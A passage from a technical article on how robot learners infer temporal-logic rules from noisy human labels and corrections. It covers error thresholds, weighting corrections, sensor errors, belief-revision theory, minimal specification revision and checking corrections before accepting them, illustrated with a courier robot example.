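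Raha and colleagues' tool, SCARLET, can also work with an error threshold. It combines simple formulas step by step instead of calling a solver. On 256 samples, with thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10%, it was faster than the MaxSAT learner and solved more samples within the time limit. This comparison also reported only speed. SCARLET does not search for formulas with "until" or with "eventually" inside "always", so it could not find the courier's one-at-a-time rule or the loose rule, G(p → F d), as written here. Its formulas also may not be the smallest possible. In Neider and Roy's survey table, the MaxSAT method is the only learner for noisy labels that guarantees a smallest formula, and the two neural-network methods guarantee nothing.

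### When the budget covers the correction

A 5% error threshold lets the learner get any 5% of the labels wrong, including a correction. Suppose the courier has 19 accepted errands, each with one parcel and one delivery, and the person then rejects {p};{p};{d}. Each of the 20 labels has a weight of 0.05, so with κ = 0.05 the learner may get one wrong. The formula F d, "a delivery happens at some point", accepts all 20 errands, including the rejected one, so its error is exactly 0.05. The learner can therefore stop at size 2 or earlier, and the person's only correction has no effect.

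In general, with D accepted traces and c corrections, the learner can ignore every correction as long as c/(D + c) is at most κ. In the example, a second correction of the same kind raises the share to 2/21, or 9.5%, and the learner has to respond. But if the learner counts each errand that nobody objects to as an accepted trace, the number of corrections it can ignore keeps growing. After 95 uneventful errands, it can ignore five. A person therefore has to object more often to change the behavior of a robot that usually behaves well.

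The strike counter would not make this mistake, because it has no "good enough" threshold. F d would have one strike and the one-at-a-time rule none, so the one-at-a-time rule would be among the leading formulas if it were on the list. However, a learner that always prefers the fewest disagreements fits a single mistaken correction just as readily as a correct one. It tolerates a mistake only when other labels contradict the formulas that fit it.

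### Giving corrections more weight

The learner can protect corrections by giving them larger weights. Gaglione and colleagues use unequal weights in a second method, which builds a decision tree out of small formulas. They noticed that when one kind of label is rare, the best short formula is often useless. With one accepted trace and 99 rejected ones, the formula "false" is right 99% of the time. They therefore give the accepted traces half of the total weight and the rejected traces the other half. (The tree method was faster than the plain MaxSAT learner, but at its fastest setting the formulas had an average size of 31 on correct labels and 57 on noisy ones, too long for most people to check.)

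For the courier, the single correction would then weigh 0.5 and each accepted errand about 0.026. With κ = 0.05, the learner has to respect the correction but may ignore one of the errands. It can't ignore two, because their combined weight would be 0.053.

The learner can also treat a correction as a hard constraint. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning program that allows both hard and soft constraints. The program infers logical rules from examples, minimising the length of the rules plus the penalties for the examples they fail to explain. An infinite penalty makes an example a hard constraint, while an example with a finite penalty can go unexplained if explaining it would lengthen the rules by more than the penalty.

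The same scoring applies to the courier's formulas. The loose rule has size 5 and the one-at-a-time rule size 7, counting a negated proposition as one symbol. If violating the correction adds a penalty of 1, the loose rule scores 6 and the one-at-a-time rule 7. Lower scores are better, so the learner keeps the loose rule and ignores the correction. With a penalty of 3, the loose rule scores 8, and the learner chooses the one-at-a-time rule. Unlike κ, a penalty does not weaken as uneventful errands accumulate.

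The opposite risk is that the correction itself is wrong. If the distracted person's rejection of {p};∅;{d} is a hard constraint, the learner can never return the one-at-a-time rule, however many slow deliveries people accept afterwards. Giving the accepted and rejected errands half the total weight each is not much safer. If this is the only rejection among 20 labels, it weighs as much as the 19 accepted errands together, and with κ = 0.05 the learner must still fit it.

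The weight of a correction relative to a demonstration should depend on how reliable each is. If a person's labels are each wrong independently with probability q, Bayes' theorem gives each label a weight of ln((1 − q)/q), much as the probabilistic learner does with its ε. A label then weighs 2.94 if the person errs 5% of the time and 0.72 if they err 32.7% of the time, so one label from the first person slightly outweighs four from the second. By this measure, a correction almost never deserves 19 times the weight of a demonstration. If one demonstration in ten were wrong, the odds that a correction was right would have to be 9¹⁹ to 1, more than a billion billion to one, to justify that ratio.

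Corrections are plausibly more reliable than silence, because someone made the effort to object. But none of these experiments measured the error rates of corrections and demonstrations separately, so any particular weight is a guess.

### When the sensor is wrong

A label can also fail to match its trace because the trace is wrong. Suppose the courier picks up two parcels and then makes a delivery, but its sensor misses the second pickup. The record is {p};∅;{d}, and the person, who saw both pickups, rejects it. The rejection looks like a mistake to anyone who sees only the record, so a learner that tolerates wrong labels may discard it even though it is correct.

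*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (July 2026) treats the two kinds of error separately. A formula only has to fit a record's label on one trace that differs from the record in at most k entries. If it fits on no such trace, the record counts as an error against κ.

With k = 1, at most one of the six entries in the record {p};∅;{d} (two propositions at three steps) may be wrong, so the record stands for seven traces: itself and the six that differ from it in one entry. One of these is {p};{p};{d}, which the one-at-a-time rule rejects. The rule is therefore consistent with the person's correction, which no longer looks like a mistake.

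However, the learner now gets much less information from the correction. The group also contains {p};∅;∅, in which the delivery never happened, and which the loose rule rejects. Both rules therefore fit the label, so the learner cannot use it to distinguish them, even though the person objected to the behaviour on which they differ. The groups also grow quickly with k. An errand of ten steps with two propositions has 20 entries, which gives 21 possible traces for k = 1, 211 for k = 2 and 6,196 for k = 4.

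The results so far are modest. In one test, the target rule was that an air conditioner must switch on at the next step whenever a room is hot and occupied, G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC). The researchers altered the recorded traces in four ways and set κ to 0.25. In three of the four cases, the new learner returned G(AC → occupied), "the air conditioner runs only when the room is occupied". This formula reverses the rule's direction and leaves out the temperature and the delay. Gaglione and colleagues' older learner returned worse formulas, such as X hot, "the room is hot at the second step". But part of the improvement came from telling the new learner which propositions the formula had to mention. When the older learner received the same information, it also returned G(AC → occupied) in one case.

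In six further tests with common patterns, the learner's formulas resembled the targets but never matched them. For example, when the target was G ¬x₀ ("x₀ never happens"), the learner returned ¬x₀, which rules out x₀ only at the first step. The researchers judged the resemblance by inspection and call their results preliminary.

Parac and colleagues' learner, Prob-IRM, uses its sensors' readings and known reliability to compute how probable each event is, and it gives priority to explaining the most certain traces. It infers a reward machine, a finite automaton that tracks progress on a task and determines the reward. In simulated environments, agents using the inferred machines did about as well as agents using handwritten ones. The environment reported whether each attempt had succeeded, so the method did not have to deal with mistaken human labels.

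Sensors can make systematic errors too. Suppose a camera detects pickups correctly 90% of the time, and three images in a row show none. If the errors are independent, together the images favour "no pickup" by 9³, or 729 to 1. But if the parcel already on board is blocking the camera, all three errors have the same cause. The courier would then miss the second pickup whenever it carries two parcels, and its records would look like slow but acceptable deliveries. The person's objections would be the only evidence of the problem, and a learner with a generous κ could dismiss them as noise.

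## Which evidence should give way when a correction contradicts the past?

Labels can contradict each other even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a person wants the courier robot to take only one parcel at a time and has rejected {p};{p};{d}. Months later, during an emergency at a hospital, the person takes over the controls, has the robot pick up two boxes of medicine and then make two deliveries, and marks the errand as acceptable. The learner has a proposition e for "there is an emergency", so the new trace is {p,e};{p,e};{d,e};{d,e}.

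A learner choosing among the three courier rules has none left. The old rejection eliminates the loose rule, G(p → F d). The new acceptance eliminates the next-step rule, G(p → X d), and the one-at-a-time rule, G(p → X(¬p U d)). An exact learner can report that its version space is empty, but that result alone doesn't identify the cause.

### Four explanations for the same labels

Both labels were sincere, and at least four different histories could have produced them. They disagree about what the robot should do on an ordinary day:

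| What happened | {p};{p};{d};{d} on an ordinary day | {p};{p};{d} on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| The person changed their mind. Customers now take several parcels in one delivery, so the loose rule is enough. | acceptable | acceptable |
| The old rule still applies, except in emergencies. | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Two people gave the labels, and they want different things. | depends on who answers | depends on who answers |
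| The person always wanted one delivery per parcel, in any order, and none of the three rules expresses that. | acceptable | unacceptable |

If one person gave both labels, the learner can tell the remaining explanations apart just by asking about the two traces in the table. To detect a disagreement between two people, the learner also has to store who gave each label. Most of the learners described so far store only the trace and its label.

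### Dropping one of the labels

The simplest policy is to keep the newest evidence and discard old labels until some formula fits the rest. Here, the learner would discard the rejection and return to the loose rule. That is right if the person changed their mind. But if the emergency was an exception, the robot will now carry two parcels every day, and if two people disagree, its behaviour will depend on who spoke last.

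A gentler version lets old labels fade, for example by halving each label's weight every month. After six months the rejection weighs 1/64, so a single new acceptance outweighs it. But people correct a robot only when it does something wrong. A robot that obeys the one-at-a-time rule never gives anyone a reason to repeat it, so the evidence fades for the rules that the robot has followed best. Fading can also be too slow. If the person rejected double pickups four times last month and has now changed their mind, the old labels still have a total weight of 2, and it takes three acceptances to outweigh them.

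Another policy ranks evidence by kind, so that safety corrections outrank demonstrations of the task. Son, Pontelli and Baral's *A Non-Monotonic Goal Specification Language for Planning with Preferences* describes a formal language for this, in which goals may be inconsistent and have priorities. Under this policy, the learner would keep the one-at-a-time rule and ignore the emergency errand. That is right if a robot carrying two parcels tips over on ramps, because it would tip over in an emergency too, but wrong if the person introduced the rule only because customers had complained about mixed-up parcels.

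The trace is the same whether or not a correction concerns safety, so somebody has to mark the ones that do. A person who states a safety rule too broadly can't narrow it with any number of demonstrations. Ranking safety above other evidence doesn't help when two safety corrections conflict, such as "never carry two parcels" and "never leave medicine behind in a fire".

### Writing the exception into the rule

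The learner can keep both labels if it adds a condition to the rule. *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics that Facilitate Elaboration Tolerant Revision of Goals* (Baral and Zhao, 2008) presents ER-LTL, a language designed for this kind of revision. In its example, an office worker asks an agent to bring coffee, then remembers that the machine may be broken and says that tea would do in that case. A colleague mentions that a new machine may have arrived, so the worker adds that if it has, the agent should bring coffee after all.

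In ordinary LTL, the worker would have to rewrite the formula after each remark. In ER-LTL, every rule carries a label, and a later rule can name that label and state an exception to it. A later rule can also state an exception to the exception, as the remark about the new machine does. A program then translates the whole list into one LTL formula. If a rule requires f₂ whenever f₁ holds, and an exception says that under condition c the requirement is f₃ instead, the translation is

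(f₁ ∧ ¬c → f₂) ∧ (f₁ ∧ c → f₃)

Baral and Zhao distinguish weak exceptions, which cancel the requirement (f₃ is "true"), from strong ones, which require the opposite (f₃ is ¬f₂). The emergency errand supports only a weak exception, because accepting an execution shows that it is allowed, not that it is required. With a strong exception, a robot that collected one box of medicine and delivered it immediately would break the rule.

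Even a weak exception leaves several possible formulas for the courier. All three below accept the emergency errand and reject {p};{p};{d}:

| Formula | Medicine never delivered: {p,e};∅ | Emergency starts after the first pickup: {p};{p,e};{d,e};{d,e} | Emergency ends before the second pickup: {p,e};{p};{d};{d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| G((p ∧ ¬e) → X(¬p U d)) | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| G((p ∧ ¬e) → X(¬p U d)) ∧ G((p ∧ e) → X F d) | rejects | rejects | accepts |
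| G(p → X((¬p ∨ e) U d)) | rejects | accepts | rejects |

The formula in the top row, the plain weak exception, cancels too much, because a robot that picks up medicine during an emergency never has to deliver it. The middle row fixes this by replacing the requirement with a looser one, "deliver at some later step". But both formulas test for an emergency at the earlier pickup, when they should test for it at the additional one. If the robot is already carrying an ordinary parcel when the alarm sounds, they forbid it to collect the medicine.

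The bottom row puts the condition where it belongs:

G(p → X((¬p ∨ e) U d))

After each pickup, the robot must make a delivery, and until then it may pick up more parcels only during an emergency (e). When e is false throughout, this is the one-at-a-time rule. It also accepts every trace that the one-at-a-time rule accepts, so adding the exception doesn't cause any previously accepted trace to be rejected.

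Two labels are too few for a learner to find this formula by itself. If the emergency happened at night, "at night" would explain them just as well as "in an emergency". The learner would have to request labels for a double pickup on a night without an emergency, and then for traces like those in the table. ER-LTL avoids the problem by having a person state the condition. Baral and Zhao present definitions and worked examples but do not test whether people can write such rules.

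A guarded exception also suits only one of the four histories. If the person has changed their mind, a robot that follows the exception will keep making unnecessary trips until the next emergency. If two people disagree, their labels differ according to who was on duty, and adding that condition to the formula doesn't determine whose wishes should count.

### Searching further, or asking

The guarded formula has nine symbols, two more than the one-at-a-time rule. A learner limited to eight symbols would not find it, so enlarging the class is sometimes the right response to an empty version space. But enlarging the class nearly always appears to work, whatever caused the conflict. As long as no single trace has both labels, some formula fits them all, and a learner that keeps enlarging its class will eventually find one. If {p};{d} is the only other labeled trace, the learner could stop at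 e ∨ X d, "there is an emergency at the first step or a delivery at the second". The version space would no longer be empty, but the person's change of mind would go unnoticed.

A larger class doesn't always contain the target either. If the person wants one delivery per parcel, the formula has to count parcels, which LTLf can't do when their number is unlimited. LTLf can do this if the robot has a maximum load, though the formula grows with that maximum.

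The remaining policy is to ask the person, and the learner can keep the question short. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) presents a planning assistant that explains conflicts between goals, including goals in LTLf. In one example, the user wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. These two goals form a minimal unsatisfiable subset because the user can achieve either one but not both. Dropping either one resolves the conflict, so each is a minimal correction subset.

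The same analysis works on labels. The courier's learner may have stored a hundred accepted errands, but the conflict involves only the rejected {p};{p};{d} and the accepted emergency errand. If either were removed, at least one of the three rules would fit the rest. The learner can therefore show the person these two recordings and ask why one was acceptable and the other was not. The person can easily answer "That was an emergency" or "I don't mind any more", and the two answers lead to different formulas.

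The robot can't ask which label is correct if nobody is available, which is likely in an emergency. If two people disagree, the answer depends on whom the robot asks, because each will sincerely confirm their own label. Someone with authority over both has to decide, or the robot needs a separate rule for each person.

### What belief revision theory requires

Logicians have studied what to give up in a conflict since Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published their theory of belief revision in 1985. The AGM theory, named after their initials, represents what an agent believes as a set K of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. Revising K by a new sentence φ gives a new set, K ∗ φ. The theory states postulates that a rational revision should satisfy. Ribeiro, Nayak and Wassermann (2019), in *Belief Change and Non-Monotonic Reasoning Sans Compactness*, list eight, including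 these four:

- Success: K ∗ φ contains φ.
- Consistency: K ∗ φ contains no contradiction, unless φ is itself contradictory.
- Inclusion: K ∗ φ contains nothing that doesn't follow from K and φ together.
- Preservation: if φ is compatible with K, the agent keeps all of its old beliefs.

Inclusion and preservation express the idea of minimal change: the agent should neither invent beliefs nor give them up unnecessarily. If φ contradicts K, the agent first gives up enough of K that the rest is consistent with φ, and then adds φ. The first step is called contraction, and it is where most of the difficulty lies.

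For the courier, K can be the set of requirements that every acceptable trace satisfies. Rejecting a trace adds a requirement to K. Accepting a trace that K forbids calls for a contraction, because the learner has to give up a requirement. A contraction enlarges the set of acceptable traces, and the learner has to decide by how much.

If the learner takes minimal change literally, it admits only the exact trace of the emergency errand and still forbids the same errand with a pause between the two deliveries. At the other extreme, the learner could give up the one-at-a-time rule and admit every trace that violates it. If this was the only rule in K, K would then contain no rules, and the robot would be allowed never to deliver its parcels. The six basic postulates for contraction allow both choices.

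To reach a sensible middle ground, the learner also needs a ranking of traces by plausibility. When it gives up a rule, it admits only the most plausible traces that violate that rule. If the ranking puts extra pickups during emergencies above all other violations, the result is a guarded exception. The postulates don't supply this ranking, so it has to come from another source.

Revision also assumes that the facts stay fixed while the agent learns more about them. When a person changes their mind, the facts change, since the old labels were correct when the person gave them. Logicians call this case update and give it its own postulates. *Belief Update Without Compactness in Non-Finitary Languages* (Ribeiro, Nayak and Wassermann, 2019) extends update to a broader range of logics. A learner that knows the person changed their mind can set aside older labels on the same question.

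The success postulate is the hardest to accept for a robot because it requires the learner to believe the latest correction, even when a distracted person has just contradicted fifty careful labels. It reasonably describes what happens once an agent has decided to believe something, but it does not help the agent decide whether to believe it.

### Why LTL makes revision harder

The standard AGM constructions assume that the logic is compact, meaning that whatever follows from a set of sentences also follows from some finite part of it. LTL is not compact. For example, the infinite list "no delivery at step 0", "no delivery at step 1" and so on implies G ¬d, "the robot never delivers", but no finite part of it does, because the robot could still deliver at a later step. LTLf is not compact either, because adding F d, "the robot eventually delivers", makes the list contradictory, although every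 finite part of the new list can be true on a long enough trace.

Compactness matters here because a classical way to give up a belief is to keep as many of the others as possible without implying it. Suppose the agent wants to give up G ¬d and adds its other sentences back one at a time. The set doesn't imply G ¬d at any finite stage, but the complete infinite list does. Compactness would rule this out and so guarantee that there is a largest set that doesn't imply G ¬d.

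Revision is still possible in logics that are not compact. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues proved that contractions satisfying all the AGM postulates exist in these logics, provided that "not" and "or" have their usual meanings and logical consequence obeys a few basic conditions. An agent can then revise its beliefs by contracting them to remove any conflict with the new information and adding that information.

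Even when a rational contraction exists, a computer may be unable to carry it out. Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, proved that whenever K contains infinitely many sentences with different meanings, some rational contractions of K are uncomputable. They take an infinite set of sentences in K and show that each way of ordering it gives a different rational contraction. There are uncountably many orderings but only countably many computer programs, so most of these contractions cannot be computed. Restricting what the agent can believe avoids the problem only if it leaves finitely many sentences with different meanings.

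Klumpp and Ribeiro then describe a large family of contractions that a program can compute. They represent beliefs by a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite traces, and the plausibility ranking by another automaton that reads two traces side by side. The ranking must satisfy a condition called maximal cut, which requires that among the traces that violate a given formula, at least one is most plausible. A ranking fails this condition if it treats traces as more plausible the later a robot breaks the rule, because for every violation there is a later one.

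Gaißer, Klumpp and Ribeiro (2026) proved in *Constructive Preference Relations* that no algorithm can decide in general whether a ranking of this kind satisfies maximal cut. They therefore give ways to construct rankings that are guaranteed to satisfy it. Some use distances between traces, and others combine several rankings in a hierarchy, which a designer could perhaps use to put safety above convenience. These results are all theorems about infinite traces, and the work includes no experiments with robots or people.

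Most learners in this field avoid the computability problem because they search formulas up to a fixed size over a fixed list of propositions. These formulas have only finitely many logically different combinations, so a program can always compute the contraction in principle. Choosing which ranking to use is harder.

### When the world is the obstacle

A robot can also have no acceptable plan even when all the evidence agrees. Suppose the person consistently wants every parcel delivered before the shop closes, and a flood has blocked the only road. A formula fits all the labels, but no plan satisfies it. The flood doesn't weaken the evidence about what the person wants, so the learner should keep its formula. The robot needs a temporary compromise, and the original requirement should apply again when the road reopens.

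Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, study how to relax a specification that a robot cannot satisfy while staying close to the original. They describe the robot's world as a map of states and possible moves, and the specification as an automaton. Each transition of the automaton has a condition, such as d ∧ ¬p, made up of literals (propositions or their negations). The task is to remove as few literals as possible from these conditions so that the robot has at least one acceptable execution. The program may not add requirements, states or transitions.

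In one example, a robot arm that can move only one object at a time is told to put Object 1 in a certain place and then put Object 2 there. It is also told to keep Object 1 out of that place until Object 2 is there. The instructions are logically compatible, but only if both objects arrive together, which the arm can't manage. The program removes one literal, so the arm moves Object 2 and leaves Object 1 where it was. No smaller change is possible, but the result is useless if the purpose was to stack Object 2 on top of Object 1.

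The courier could have the same problem. Suppose it must collect a parcel and follow the next-step rule, but the nearest customer is two steps from the shelf. After a pickup, its automaton is in a state where a delivery is due. The automaton leaves this state on d ∧ ¬p and stays there on d ∧ p, because the robot has taken another parcel. Deleting one literal, d, from the condition for leaving removes the duty to deliver. Giving the robot time to travel requires deleting two literals, d and p, from the condition for staying, so the minimal revision is the one that leaves the parcel undelivered.

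Finding the minimum is also hard. Kim and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Deleting a literal from one transition can open moves in many parts of the map, so the number of further deletions a step requires depends on which literals the program has already deleted along the route. If each deletion opened just one move, the program could find the route with the fewest deletions the way a navigation app finds the shortest route.

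In 2012, the researchers encoded the problem for a SAT solver to get an exact answer, but this handled only small systems, such as a single robot in an environment of medium complexity. In the same year, two of them presented a faster approximate method based on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, and the 2014 paper analyses that method further. For each state, the method stores the smallest set of deletions it has found that lets the robot reach that state. It always finds a workable revision if one exists, though not always the smallest.

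The researchers compared this approximate method with a brute-force search on 200 random problems at each of six sizes. At the largest size, 529 nodes, brute force solved 137 problems within eight hours each, taking 36 minutes on average. The approximate method solved all 200 in about two seconds on average. Where both finished, its revisions were never more than a third larger than the minimum. This size comparison excludes the problems that were too hard for brute force, and the researchers also constructed cases in which the approximate revision is larger than the minimum by an arbitrarily large factor.

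Several revisions may be equally small. In an example with a robot touring four areas, three revisions tied, and the program returned one of them. Kim and colleagues want the robot to offer the user a choice of achievable plans, which seems wise because the number of deletions is a poor measure of what a person cares about.

A failed plan can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. The courier that can't reach its customer in one step may be following a next-step rule that nobody wanted. Before relaxing anything, the learner should check whether another formula that fits the labels, such as the one-at-a-time rule, would let the robot act.

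### Checking a correction before obeying it

Sometimes the robot can check whether a correction is true. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents GAVA, a program that treats a user's correction as a hypothesis. GAVA accepts the correction, rejects it, inspects the world or asks the user to clarify, depending on which option has the lowest expected cost.

In one example, the robot has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and the user says it is in cabinet 2. GAVA initially assigns this claim a probability of 0.5. If a wrong decision costs 1, accepting and rejecting the claim both have an expected cost of 0.5. Asking costs 0.25 and looking costs 0.10, so the robot opens the cabinet. It finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. If the initial probability had been 0.95, accepting would have had an expected cost of 0.05, and the robot would have accepted the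 claim without checking.

Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. From 162 starting situations they generated 972 corrections, half of them false, each naming the location of an object. Always accepting or always rejecting the corrections was right half the time. GAVA judged all of them correctly, and so did a robot that always checked. Looking inside a container in this simulation gives a complete and accurate list of its contents, so the perfect score shows only that checking works when observation is perfect.

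The more informative tests measured the effort spent on extra actions and questions, counting one action as one unit. A version of GAVA used where objects had been in training examples to estimate how plausible each claim was. It spent 0.49 fewer units per run than when it treated every claim as equally likely to be true or false, and 0.60 fewer in a repeat on other situations. It made four factual errors in the 340 runs of the first set and four in the 308 runs of the repeat. In the repeat, a robot that relied on the same plausibility estimates without checking or asking made 32 errors.

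It is less clear that looking is better than asking. GAVA's average total cost was 0.21 lower than that of a robot that had the same estimates and could ask but not look, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 lower to 0.22 higher. Every method completed every task, so the study doesn't show that checking prevents failures. The researchers simulated the users and chose their error rates.

GAVA handles claims about facts and about how to carry out an action, and does not revise temporal formulas. A robot can open a cabinet to see whether a saltshaker is inside, but it can't observe whether carrying two parcels is acceptable. Some corrections contain both a factual claim and a claim about what is acceptable. If someone tells the courier, "It's an emergency, take both," the robot could check with the hospital whether there is an emergency, but the person decides whether an emergency justifies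 the second parcel.
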